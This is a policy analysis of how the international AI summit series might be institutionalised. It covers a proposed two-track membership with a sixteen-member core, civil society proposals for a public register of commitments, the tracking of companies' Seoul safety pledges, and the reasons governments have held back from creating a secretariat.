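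The two tracks are closest to the blended model, but they divide participants by subject as well as by status. A guest at the G20 can join a discussion of the same topics as the members. Under the two-track plan, Brazil could come to the summit and discuss how AI might improve its schools or hospitals, while the core group negotiated the text on advanced AI without it. (In diplomacy, "track two" usually means unofficial talks among people such as academics and former officials, as the ITU explains. Both tracks in the Oxford memo include governments.)

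This division was milder at Bletchley, where a smaller leaders' session agreed on a further statement about safety testing, but the governments outside that session had still endorsed the main text on frontier AI. Under the two-track plan, those governments would have no part in the frontier AI text.

### The sixteen suggested members

Velasco and colleagues propose four criteria for Track 1:

- national AI capabilities
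- jurisdiction over organisations that develop state-of-the-art AI
- a concentration of expert talent
- established or developing regulation

On this basis they suggest that Track 1 would "potentially" include fifteen countries and the European Union. They also want governments to review the criteria from time to time.

The criteria have no thresholds, and the memo joins them with "and/or", so they could justify very different membership lists. If a country needed jurisdiction over a leading developer, the group might be limited to the United States, China and a few others. If developing regulation were enough, dozens of countries would qualify. Brazil and Kenya would have a good case, since participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop named both, along with South Korea, as emerging regulatory models.

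Kenya's absence from the list is particularly hard to explain. When the memo came out, nine countries and the EU belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, and all of them except Kenya are on the list. Velasco and colleagues also mention geographical diversity as a consideration in choosing a core group, but it is not one of their four criteria.

All sixteen suggested members took part in the Bletchley summit, including Britain, which hosted it. The other thirteen participants would lose their place in the discussion of advanced AI.

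| Region | At Bletchley and on the Track 1 list | At Bletchley but not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | None | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Latin America | None | Brazil, Chile |
| North America | Canada, United States | None |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Indonesia, Philippines |
| Middle East and Türkiye | United Arab Emirates | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
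| Europe | EU, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, United Kingdom | Ireland, Switzerland, Ukraine |

Europe would have seven of the sixteen seats, while Africa and Latin America would lose all five of theirs. The EU could speak for Ireland, but the other twelve countries without seats would depend on a member to raise their concerns.

### Why Switzerland could not have hosted

If governments had adopted the memo's hosting rules soon after it appeared, they would have had to choose the host of a June 2027 summit by June 2025 to give two years' notice. After India, it might have been Europe's turn. Only the region's Track 1 countries could then have bid: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Britain and France had already hosted. Switzerland, which said that month that it wanted to host, would have been ineligible.

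If the turn had gone to Africa, the memo's example of a region, no country could have bid. The memo allows for this by calling for regional rotation only "when feasible", but in practice the summit would rotate among the regions that already have members.

Switzerland's omission from the list also conflicts with another of the memo's recommendations, to hold summits in neutral venues. Velasco and colleagues favour these because the major AI powers are more likely to come to them, and few countries have a stronger reputation for neutrality. They could reply that the list was only a suggestion and that a review might have added Switzerland, whose technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne give it a good claim to expert talent. No other past or announced host is missing from the list, so this may look like a single oversight.

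But a different membership list would have excluded a different host. GPAI's 2022 terms also reserved its summit for members, because the elected chair normally hosted it. The OECD's current list of GPAI members includes Switzerland, the 2027 host, but not the Emirates, the announced host for 2028. A similar rule with those members would have allowed Switzerland to host but not the Emirates.

The criteria for Track 1 identify countries whose agreement on advanced AI matters, but a good host needs other qualities, such as money, a suitable venue and tolerable relations with both the United States and China. It would make more sense to let any participating government bid to host and have the core members choose. Governments could instead admit each prospective host to the core, but membership would then depend partly on who was willing to organise a conference.

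### What a small core gains and loses

A small group can usually agree on more than a large one, because each additional government may want to weaken a different sentence of the agreement. Only a few governments have authority over the leading AI developers. If those few agreed on how companies should test their models, people elsewhere would benefit even if their own governments had not signed. Roughly half of the world's population lives in the suggested core countries, mostly in China and India, so the group is also less narrow than it looks.

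It is unclear, though, how much easier agreement would become. The New Delhi Declaration was vague, but not only because it had 91 endorsers. The United States avoided specific commitments there, and both it and China would be in Track 1. A core group of sixteen would remove many possible objections but keep those that are probably hardest to overcome.

Exclusion also reduces legitimacy, which Velasco and colleagues define as broad recognition that a forum is fair, representative and entitled to decide. The loss is greater now than when they wrote the memo. Britain could invite 27 countries to Bletchley without taking a place away from anyone, because there had been no earlier summit. India later emphasised that it was the first host from the Global South. Brookings links the summits' shift from safety towards wider use of AI to a desire in much of the world to share in the technology, and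 to a fear that economic and regulatory barriers will prevent this. A charter that offered most of the New Delhi endorsers only the second track would tend to confirm that fear.

India would be in an awkward position. It presented itself in New Delhi as a bridge to other developing countries, but it would belong to a group that excluded most of them. It might refuse to join on those terms, or join and press for more members.

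Velasco and colleagues respond to the charge of exclusion by saying that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly, so the summits do not need to duplicate those institutions. But they also say that no other forum is dedicated to advanced AI. If they are right on both points, a country outside Track 1 can discuss AI in general elsewhere but has no forum that concentrates on the most capable systems. Track 2 does not fill this gap, because it mainly covers how AI can serve the public interest.

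Excluding countries from membership matters because a country can suffer from advanced AI without developing any. A hospital in Nairobi is as exposed to an AI-assisted cyberattack as one in Madrid, but Kenya, unlike Spain, would not help write the text on such risks. Companies might also move some work to countries that had no part in writing the rules and saw little reason to adopt them.

Seats for regional organisations might reduce the problem without enlarging the core much. The EU is already on the list, and the G20 gave the African Union a seat in 2023. One seat each for the African Union, a Latin American organisation and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, would bring the core to nineteen. These organisations have less authority over their members than the EU has, so they could not promise as much, but they could see drafts and object to them.

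The G20 had been meeting for 24 years when the African Union joined. Founding members have a lasting advantage when admission requires consensus, because any one of them can keep an applicant out. GPAI admitted members by a two-thirds vote in 2022, but the OECD's conditions for joining show that it has required consensus since merging with the OECD's AI work. Consensus may cause little trouble among like-minded countries, but in a group that included both the United States and China, each could veto applicants it considered too close to the other. A charter that started with a small core of members would therefore need an easier admission rule from the beginning, because members who already had a veto would have little reason to give it up.

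Governments could also define membership by what countries agree to do, rather than by ranking them. Any government could join the core if it paid a share of the costs, sent qualified experts to the interim meetings and reported each year on its promises. Switzerland and Kenya could both have joined on these terms. GPAI already requires applicants to show that they can nominate knowledgeable experts and to pay a fee. The core could grow too large to negotiate well, but it would probably not reach 91 members, because many governments that are happy to endorse a declaration would not take on yearly work.

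### Companies as members or observers

The memo leaves open whether AI companies in Track 1 should be members or observers. Velasco and colleagues see clear advantages in including them, because companies know the technology, would have to carry out much of what the summit agrees, and may support a result more readily if they helped to shape it. Leaving them out would affirm the role of states but could make the discussion less informed.

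Velasco and colleagues expect the choice of companies to be fairly easy because only a handful work on advanced AI. However, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, according to the ITU. If each had a seat, there would be as many companies as suggested governments and the EU combined. More than half were American, so giving them all seats would also upset the balance between countries. And companies would vote on texts about how governments should regulate them.

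Observer status avoids most of this. Under GPAI's 2022 terms, an observer could attend for a year or a single meeting and speak when the chair invited it, but could not take part in decisions. Members could withdraw the status by a two-thirds vote. AI companies would lose little by not having a vote, because they would still have to agree to any voluntary commitments made in their name, as they did in Seoul.

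A charter could make observer status depend on keeping earlier promises. The ITU cites a civil society tracker that checked the sixteen companies' Seoul commitments after the February 2025 deadline. Six companies had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. A strict rule would have kept ten companies out of the Paris summit. But governments would most want to question these companies, so it might be better to let them attend if they publicly explain the delay.

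Civil society groups have no comparable place in the memo's Track 1, although they could be observers on the same terms. They would also need funding to attend. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop asked for travel funds and help with visas, and those from poorer regions said they could not take part without this support. AI companies can pay for their own travel to Geneva, so a charter that gave both groups the same status but no travel budget would mostly benefit the companies.

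## Civil society proposals for a coordinating body and a register of commitments

After the New Delhi summit, civil society groups also asked for more structure. They wanted someone to check what governments and companies had done about their promises, and they wanted a say in summits they had mostly attended as audience members or panelists. They were less concerned than Velasco and colleagues with keeping the series focused on frontier AI.

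In Tech Policy Press in March 2026, Elonnai Hickok, Shashank Mohan, Jason Pielemeier and Jhalak Kakkar criticised the summit series for lacking a governing framework, central secretariat or coordinating body. Hickok and Pielemeier run the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, academics and investors. Mohan and Kakkar work at the Centre for Communication Governance, part of National Law University Delhi. The four argue that without a multi-year agenda or an open process for choosing hosts, groups outside government can only react to whatever the next host announces, which makes it hard for them to raise money, plan travel or keep working on a subject.

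The four authors also complain that nobody tracks promises from one summit to the next, and that hosts have no settled way of using outside comments in their texts. They say the attention that India gave to poorer countries may fade once the summit moves to Geneva. India made room for civil society, and the authors' side event drew more than 400 people. But the organisers did not admit civil society on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and company executives attended.

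### The remedies

The Global Network Initiative and the Delhi centre published ten recommendations on 26 February, five days after the summit closed. Half concern participation in the summits. Under these, organisers should hold regular open consultations on a published timetable, attend meetings where civil society groups already gather, accept contributions in several forms, help with visas and travel, and give weight to people whom AI discussions usually leave out.

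Other proposals aim to give outsiders more influence over the summits. The Global Network Initiative wants committees or working groups with seats for them. It also wants organisers to publish a roadmap, a calendar, the written submissions and an explanation of how the submissions affected the final decisions. For the series as a whole, it recommends that governments take stock of past promises, clarify how they will choose hosts and coordinate themes, and learn from internet governance. It also recommends that the summits coordinate with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets next in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

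The ten recommendations include "coordination frameworks", which could be a few pages of published rules, but not a secretariat. The March article does not specify who would sit on a coordinating body or what it could decide, so a government that agreed with the proposal would still have to design the body.

Many of their remedies do not need a permanent office, since any host can publish a calendar or explain what it did with submissions. An office also may not be enough. The UN's Global Dialogue has a formal mandate and two co-chairs, but just after its first session, several civil society organisations said they had not been able to engage. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) says participants described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

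People who agree that the series needs a coordinating body may still disagree about whom it should invite to which discussions. In Tech Policy Press, Hickok and her co-authors ask for "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, while Velasco and colleagues want two separate tracks.

### A public register

On 6 May 2026 the same two organisations held an online workshop with OFCOM, the Swiss communications office. More than 65 people took part, in groups for Africa, Latin America, Asia, Europe and North America. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants wanted a public register listing an owner and a timeline for each commitment, mid-cycle reviews, and some form of independent monitoring.

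If a government promised in Geneva to open a public computing centre to researchers from poorer countries, the register would name the ministry responsible and the date by which the first researchers should have access. About halfway to the next summit, the ministry would report its progress and someone outside the ministry would check the report. Because the entry would be public, researchers still waiting for access could object.

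The regional groups differed on how far to go. The Asian group suggested asking for an owner and a review process in every session proposal, so that organisers would have both before anyone made commitments. The Latin American group wanted enforceable language on human rights safeguards, digital sovereignty, the environment and supply chains. The North American group hoped for annual reviews of named members in the long run, but thought a simple tracker might be a more achievable start.

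The Asian group's idea seems the most useful, because a register is of little use if the promises in it are vague. Enforceable language would also help, but governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration because it was voluntary might not endorse a binding one. A voluntary promise can still include a deadline and name who is responsible for meeting it.

Participants also suggested linking summit commitments to the UN dialogue, national AI strategies and human rights reporting. A ministry that ignored a question from the summit might then have to answer it elsewhere. But the proposal leaves open who would keep the register, who would pay for it and what would happen if the owner of a commitment missed a deadline.

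A consultation with more business people and academics produced a similar request. GenAI Zürich, which runs an AI conference, and the ICT4Peace foundation held a roundtable with 42 participants on 1 April 2026 and received 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. Roundtable participants included people from Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, Swisscom and the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) recommends setting up a follow-up mechanism before the summit, or at least planning how to implement and track the summit's results. Several respondents went further and proposed a standing platform in Geneva.

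The timing matters because a host has the most staff and political interest before its summit. The consultation is weaker evidence of how much people care about follow-up, because follow-up is thirteenth in a list of fifteen recommendations that also covers computing power and investment. ICT4Peace does not present the responses as a representative survey, but they show that some of the demand comes from people who are not campaigners.

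### The three models

Workshop participants discussed three systems as models for the register. One was the Universal Periodic Review, in which the UN Human Rights Council examines the human rights record of every UN member state every four to five years. The state submits a report, and the UN human rights office compiles information from UN bodies and summarises submissions from civil society groups and others. Other governments then question the state and make recommendations. The state declares which recommendations it accepts, and the next review covers what it has done about them.

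Workshop participants were interested in the traffic-light ratings that organisations following up these reviews use to mark progress as green, amber or red. The public answer may be more valuable for the AI summits, because it forces a government to accept or decline each recommendation. But the review depends on governments attending, and the United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

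In countries that join the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay to the government and the government discloses what it receives, so that differences show up. A national group of officials, companies and civil society oversees the work. An international board checks each country against a common standard and can suspend it.

AI summits could borrow the idea of asking both companies and governments to report. If a company reported that it had let a government's AI safety institute test a model before release, the institute could confirm it. This would not work for promises about a company's internal decisions, which no government sees. Countries can also leave such a scheme, as the United States did in 2017.

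The Global Network Initiative reviews how its member companies respond when governments ask them to censor users or hand over data. Independent assessors with access to internal information examine a company's policies and cases. A board representing companies, civil society, academics and investors then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the initiative's principles. The public sees much less than the assessors do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left in 2013 because it thought secret surveillance orders kept companies from being candid even inside the initiative.

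That system probably comes closest to what AI companies would accept, since they have secrets to protect and some are already members. But the initiative also co-organised the workshop, so its place on the list is not an independent recommendation.

All three models have permanent staff. The UN human rights office supports the periodic review, the extractives initiative has a secretariat in Oslo, and the Global Network Initiative has its own employees. The workshop participants wanted something lightweight. A plain list of promises might qualify, but regular reviews, assessors and published answers would need people to organise them every year.

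Some people in the same circles want far more than a register. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting at the UN's Geneva offices attended by 180 people, including 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. Participants in one discussion considered a permanent governance body and mentioned the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' controls on money laundering, as a possible model. They also discussed replacing large technology companies' voluntary commitments with legal obligations, which would require legislation rather than a summit declaration.

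### The Seoul promises as a register entry

The safety commitments companies made at Seoul are a good test case for a register because outsiders have already tried to track them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises them as three outcomes expected of companies, but a register would need to break them into smaller units. According to the ITU, companies promised to test their models by attacking them, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit. Of these, only the promise to publish had a clear deadline and a result anyone could look up.

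The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, built its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether companies had kept that promise. The deadline was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and the group announced its findings nine days later. It compared what each of the sixteen original signatories had published with the components of the commitment, and gave each company a letter grade. The ITU took its count of six companies that fully met the commitments from this tracker.

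No company scored higher than Anthropic's B-, and six got an F. A company could do everything it had promised and still get a mediocre grade, because The Midas Project also judged quality and found the risk thresholds vague. Both judgements are useful, but a register should record them separately, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a framework is any good, and there is much less room to disagree about whether it was published on time.

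Even the factual part of a register takes some judgement. The Midas Project listed Meta among the companies that had not fulfilled every component. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Meta among twelve companies that had published a policy. Both can be right, since a published policy can be incomplete. In its policy, Meta also promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. A register that recorded only whether a company had published a policy would omit these conditions.

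An update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more companies to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. METR counts four that joined after the original sixteen. Twelve policies had been published at the time of its count, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one.

By December 2025 the content of the frameworks was a bigger problem than their number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found wording so vague that readers often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

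Put together, the entry for this one promise might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | Publish a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI |
| Made by | Sixteen companies in May 2024; four more later |
| Made to | The British and South Korean governments, and the public |
| Owner | A named person at each company (to be supplied) |
| Deadline | 10 February 2025; unclear for companies that joined late |
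| Status at the deadline | Six met, four partly met, six missed (ITU, citing the tracker) |
| Later status | Twelve companies with a published policy (METR) |
| Quality, recorded separately | No grade above B- (The Midas Project); median score about 18% in December 2025 |
| Company's reply | To be requested from each company |

The entry would also need dates and copies of old versions, because a company can publish a good framework and weaken it later, and a status of "met" from February 2025 may not apply to the rewritten version. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described a general move toward weaker safety pledges.

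### Tracking from outside

A small non-profit checked sixteen companies within days of the deadline and published failing grades. It did not need a secretariat or a summit host's permission to do this.

In *Building Momentum*, the Partnership on AI promised to track commitments from past summits as well as future ones. It also planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. In July 2026, it announced a Global AI Progress Hub (Partnership on AI, 2026), where organisations will document what they are doing and what it has achieved. An annual report will independently assess this record. The hub is to begin tracking actions that come out of summits, and will open to the public in spring 2027.

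A hub that relies on organisations to document their own work will probably receive most of its submissions from those with something good to report. Partners also help fund the hub, and the Partnership on AI has more than 150 of them across different sectors. This need not bias the annual report, but readers will want to know who graded whom and whether the results include organisations that sent nothing.

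For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information and a survey. Axios reports that five companies completed the survey and that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. Mistral and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. They and DeepSeek received failing grades, and the public most needed an explanation from these three companies.

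Companies would find it harder to ignore the British and South Korean governments, which received their promises, than to ignore outsiders. The two governments could also settle what a promise meant, for example whether a policy with an escape clause counts, while outsiders can only argue for their interpretation.

Outside groups also lack access to companies' internal information. Public documents can show that a framework exists, but seldom whether a company followed it when a model came close to a threshold. The Global Network Initiative's assessors can examine a company's internal practices because the company agreed to this when it joined, but signing a summit commitment gives no outside group a similar right.

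Government promises may be even harder to track than company promises. The Seoul tracker could give clear results because companies had promised a particular document by a particular date. If a declaration only commits ninety governments to encourage cooperation on skills, an outside group has to guess which ministry is responsible and what would count as success, and no government has to answer its questions.

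Switzerland, the next host, could fix part of this without a secretariat or anyone else's consent. It could refuse to list a new initiative among the Geneva summit's results unless the sponsors supplied an owner, a deadline, a measure of success and a contact who would answer questions. Outside groups could then keep the register and publish it even if a later host lost interest. Applying the same requirements to the main declaration would be harder, because other governments must agree to every line.

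The outside groups would also have to last. The hub will open at most about three months before the Geneva summit. The Global Network Initiative has set up volunteer policy working groups that meet monthly from October 2026 to June 2027. Their last scheduled meeting is in the month of the summit, when there will be new promises to follow up.

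## What governments have done and why they have held back

Non-profits and volunteers have begun to do some of the work of a standing body. Governments have done less. They name hosts further ahead than they did in 2024, but as of December 2026 the series still has no secretariat, charter or agreed list of members.

### The Oxford memo's timetable

In a memo published on 3 February 2025, Velasco and colleagues suggested deadlines six and twelve months away, followed by a review. Counted from publication, the deadlines fell in August 2025 and February 2026.

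| Step | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the hosts of the next three summits | August 2025 | India and Switzerland had come forward by then; the Emirates followed in February 2026 |
| Begin setting up a secretariat | August 2025 | No secretariat announced |
| Settle who takes part | February 2026 | Each host still decides |
| Have three successive hosts plan together | February 2026 | Successive hosts cooperate, but without a published roadmap |
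| Write standard handover procedures | February 2026 | None published |
| Engage regularly with UN discussions | February 2026 | Occasional contact |
| Review the new structure | After February 2026 | No new structure to review |

Only the first step is more or less complete. It was probably the easiest, because a government that volunteers to host pays for it and asks nobody else to give anything up. Governments skipped the harder part of the proposal, in which core members would have voted on competing bids.

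Summit hosts have differed in how much they engage with the UN. India's summit largely sidelined the UN's work on AI, according to the researcher Marília Maciel, whose critique Digital Watch summarises. Switzerland has paid the UN more attention and announced its summit's date at a UN meeting, but this falls short of regular engagement.

The Paris summit opened a week after the memo appeared, and the New Delhi summit opened two weeks after the twelve-month deadline. This left governments without a summit at which leaders could agree to create a secretariat or settle the membership in time. Interim meetings might have helped, but they too were only proposed. The missed deadlines alone are therefore weak evidence that governments disliked the ideas. The fact that leaders then met in New Delhi and agreed to neither step is stronger evidence.

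### What Switzerland has said

Switzerland has the best opportunity to act next, and its officials have discussed the subject several times. Thomas Schneider, vice-director of OFCOM, spoke in New Delhi the day after President Parmelin announced the Geneva summit. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) argued that AI is too broad for any single institution or instrument to govern. He said Switzerland would build on existing forums without duplicating them and act only as a facilitator.

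He compared AI to engines, which nobody expects one institution to govern. Over two hundred years, countries have developed thousands of technical, legal and social norms for engines and the machines and vehicles that use them. Rules for aircraft are more uniform internationally than rules for cars, because cars mostly stay in one country.

The comparison is a good argument against a world authority for AI, but it hardly counts against a small secretariat for a series of meetings. It may even support one, because civil aviation, which Schneider chose to illustrate close harmonisation, has a specialised UN agency with permanent staff. Schneider also does not oppose formal agreements. He led the negotiations among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

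The idea of a permanent body reached Swiss officials directly that spring. Schneider and Ambassador Reubi helped moderate the Zurich roundtable in April, and its written submissions included proposals for what ICT4Peace called "a standing Geneva platform or permanent governance mechanism". Schneider had asked contributors to consider likely opponents as well as allies, and a given political outcome's chances of success. By that test, a permanent body would need the major powers to at least tolerate it.

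A month later, OFCOM told the online workshop that it wanted to help establish continuity in the series' work. The Global Network Initiative reports that OFCOM was considering how to institutionalise the summits in a way that adds value and does not overlap with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance or the ITU's AI for Good summit. This is the clearest interest a host has expressed in institutionalising the series, but it is not a commitment, and "institutionalise" could mean anything from sharing a file of documents to creating an organisation with a budget.

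The Swiss Federal Council's official strategy of August 2026 is less explicit. It aims for partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches with a lasting impact beyond the summit. These could include a secretariat, but the wording more naturally describes the results of one summit than the rules for later ones. OFCOM describes the strategy as open enough to accommodate new developments, so additions remain possible. Swiss officials may have dropped the idea of institutionalising the series, or they may be discussing it privately with other governments.

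Pressure for a more ambitious summit has also come from the Swiss parliament. Andrey (2026), a Green member of the lower house, reports in the column *Parldigi direkt* that members of every parliamentary group submitted motions demanding more ambition and the money to pay for it. The Federal Council hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motions.

Gerhard Andrey wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel has been for banks for over fifty years, the place where the world negotiates rules for the greatest risks. Basel's committee of banking supervisors has defined members and a permanent secretariat, and its standards are not legally binding. A similar body for AI would go further than most proposals for the summits. But Andrey does not ask for a secretariat for the series, and he writes that the June 2027 summit must make the difference, not a later one. A government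 that takes this advice may concentrate on results at that summit and leave later ones to their hosts.

### Offices for single projects

Governments accept permanent staff for specific projects that come out of the summits. The oldest example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley to review the scientific evidence. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, provided its secretariat. By early 2025 the project had the support of 30 countries, the UN and the EU. The United States did not back the report in 2026, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), but the work continued without US support.

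India likewise offered to provide a secretariat for the Trusted AI Commons, an initiative from its own summit. Outside the series, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, the head of the ITU and the chief executive of Salesforce launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It has about 44 members, including heads of state, leaders of UN agencies and technology executives, and focuses mainly on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

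These examples make it unlikely that governments object to new offices in general. A secretariat for a single project has a narrow task, usually has a sponsor to fund it, and affects only those who choose to take part. Britain could support the safety report without asking India to discuss it in New Delhi. A secretariat for the whole series would serve hosts that had not asked for it and record promises that some of them would rather not be reminded of.

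Separate projects are easy to create, but having many of them can cause problems, as the criticism of New Delhi's many new charters and platforms suggests. Each project can keep good records of its own activities, but none is responsible for the records of the whole series. Governments might reduce this problem by asking an existing project's secretariat to also keep the list of summit commitments. The safety report's office would be a poor choice, since its authors need to stay out of disputes about which government met its commitments.

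### Control over the summit

None of the Swiss statements accepts or rejects a secretariat by name. Governments rarely explain why they have not created something, so most explanations for their caution involve some inference.

One of the better-supported explanations for why governments have held back is that hosts want to keep control. Drawing on the experience of past organisers, Velasco and colleagues warn that rigid rules could deter governments from taking part. Every host so far has also used its freedom to choose a title, widen the agenda or promote its own industry.

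The wish to keep control explains why a current host might resist a committee or a fixed guest list. It is a weaker explanation for Britain, South Korea and France, which have already hosted. They would give up little under new rules and could gain a way to hold later hosts to what they had negotiated. If control were the whole explanation, former hosts should be the strongest supporters of a standing structure. But they may hope to host again, or their interest may have faded when their teams disbanded.

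The Swiss case also complicates the explanation, because Switzerland is considering how to institutionalise the series even though, as a host, it would lose some control. It has less to lose than most hosts, since any structure agreed in Geneva would take effect mainly after its own summit. The Emirates would be the first host constrained by it. Switzerland therefore has an incentive to propose rules and the Emirates have an incentive to delay them, although neither government has publicly suggested that they disagree.

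### Disagreement about the purpose

At the Paris summit, governments disagreed openly about what the series was for. RUSI describes a leaked draft of the French statement that alluded only in passing to the aims of Bletchley. It also cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted the statement not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Vice-President JD Vance then told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

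More recent evidence comes from the consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups ranked safety first. The consultation concerned a different forum, and its results depend on who chose to write in. Still, they may help explain why researchers and campaigners have been keener than governments on a structure to protect the summits' work on frontier AI, which many governments may not see as the part most in need of protection.

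Yet the UN's member states created the Dialogue despite these differences. They gave it four themes (opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights) so that every government could find something it cared about. The AI summits could have done the same. Disagreement about purpose therefore explains the lack of a charter focused on advanced AI better than it explains the lack of any structure at all, because an office could record every promise without governments agreeing on which subject mattered most.

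### American opposition to new bodies

The United States has the best-documented position of any government. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. An executive order in June 2026 took a similar approach at home. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

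In practice, Washington does cooperate with other countries on AI. It sent an adviser from the White House science office to the Dialogue's first session in July, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. It also leads Pax Silica, a grouping that aims to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 and still coordinates it. After its second summit in June 2026, the grouping had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, and 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on the opportunities of AI.

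Pax Silica is based on a non-binding declaration, and some participants in a Brookings discussion that July complained that it had no public framework or roadmap. But the State Department provides continuity between its meetings, as a secretariat would. This suggests that the United States objects mainly to bodies that it does not lead or that might regulate American companies. Washington might see a records office for the AI summits as harmless administration, or as a first step towards the global governance that Kratsios rejected.

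There is no public evidence that the United States has vetoed a summit secretariat, and it would not need a veto to prevent one. A few interested governments could pay for a small office without American money, but they may hesitate because they fear that Washington would send only junior officials, or nobody, to a more formal summit. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that any forum is more likely to make progress if the United States engages with it, and other governments probably think the same. If so, they are held back partly by the opposition they expect, and they never find out whether Washington would have objected.

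### Rivalry with China

China is more willing than the United States to create formal organisations. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier and which will tentatively be based in the city. Speakers in the Brookings discussion were unimpressed. They noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and some described the initiative as more about optics than clear commitments.

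Beijing's organisation and Washington's Pax Silica now pull other governments in different directions. Some participants in the discussion feared that together they would strengthen the idea that countries must choose a side. The AI summits are unusual in attracting both powers, probably partly because they have no membership rules. A host can invite the United States and China without deciding what rank either holds, who else qualifies or where an office should be. Governments have to settle those questions once they draft a membership list or choose a home for a secretariat.

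In early 2026, India decided to join Pax Silica and was also due to host that year's summit of the BRICS countries, which include China. A proposal for fixed members or a permanent seat could have upset India's relations with either group. This is a plausible reason for India to leave the matter alone, although Indian officials have not said so.

The rivalry is much less of an obstacle where membership is universal. Every UN member state may attend the Global Dialogue, so nobody had to bargain over seats. The rivalry is also less of an obstacle to a records office than to a core group, provided both sides accept the office's employer. One contributor to the Swiss consultation argued that Switzerland should engage China, because neutral convening is credible only if it includes both sides. Both powers would likewise have to see some benefit in any office in Geneva, and neither could regard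 it as the other's project.

### The UN's competing forum

Swiss officials named duplication with the UN as a concern, so this explanation is less speculative than most. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue after committing to it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, the exhibition centre where Switzerland will hold its summit. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to give all 193 member states a seat alongside companies, researchers and civil society. La Télé reported that people from more than 170 countries took part.

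The Dialogue has several features that the proposals would give the AI summits, including a founding resolution, two co-chairs and a joint secretariat that draws on different parts of the UN. A separate scientific panel of 40 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, informs its discussions. A foreign ministry with only a handful of AI specialists might reasonably question why it should help pay for a similar structure for the summits.

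*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in November Secretary-General António Guterres called for a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year. Governments that take the request seriously may wait to see what comes of it before reorganising the summits. Governments that dislike the proposed framework may also wait, since strengthening the summits could look like support for more AI governance of any kind.

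Velasco and colleagues foresaw the overlap and proposed that the Dialogue be the broad forum and the summits an agile complement focused on advanced AI, with coordinated schedules and shared information. That division made more sense then than it does now. Safety is one of the Dialogue's four themes, and the scientific panel's first report covers the growing abilities of AI agents and the weakness of methods for controlling them. The AI summits, meanwhile, have moved towards the public-interest topics that the UN already discusses. A secretariat would be hard to justify if the summits shared the Dialogue's agenda and easier to justify if they kept to advanced AI, but governments would first have to agree to that focus.

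Participants in the Brookings discussion found the Dialogue abstract and pointed out that its present mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel has a three-year term. The summit series has no mandate, but its host for 2028 has been announced, so it is currently planned further ahead than the Dialogue. If the General Assembly does not renew the Dialogue, fear of duplication will no longer be a strong reason to leave the summits as they are.

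A division of labour could also avoid most of the overlap. One speaker in the same discussion thought that the UN could coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. Rösti told the Dialogue that Switzerland wanted its summit to link norm-setting more closely with science, technology and practical uses. Both ideas assume that someone keeps track of what each forum is doing. An existing UN office could take on that task, and the summits would then need little more than a contact person.

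### Cost

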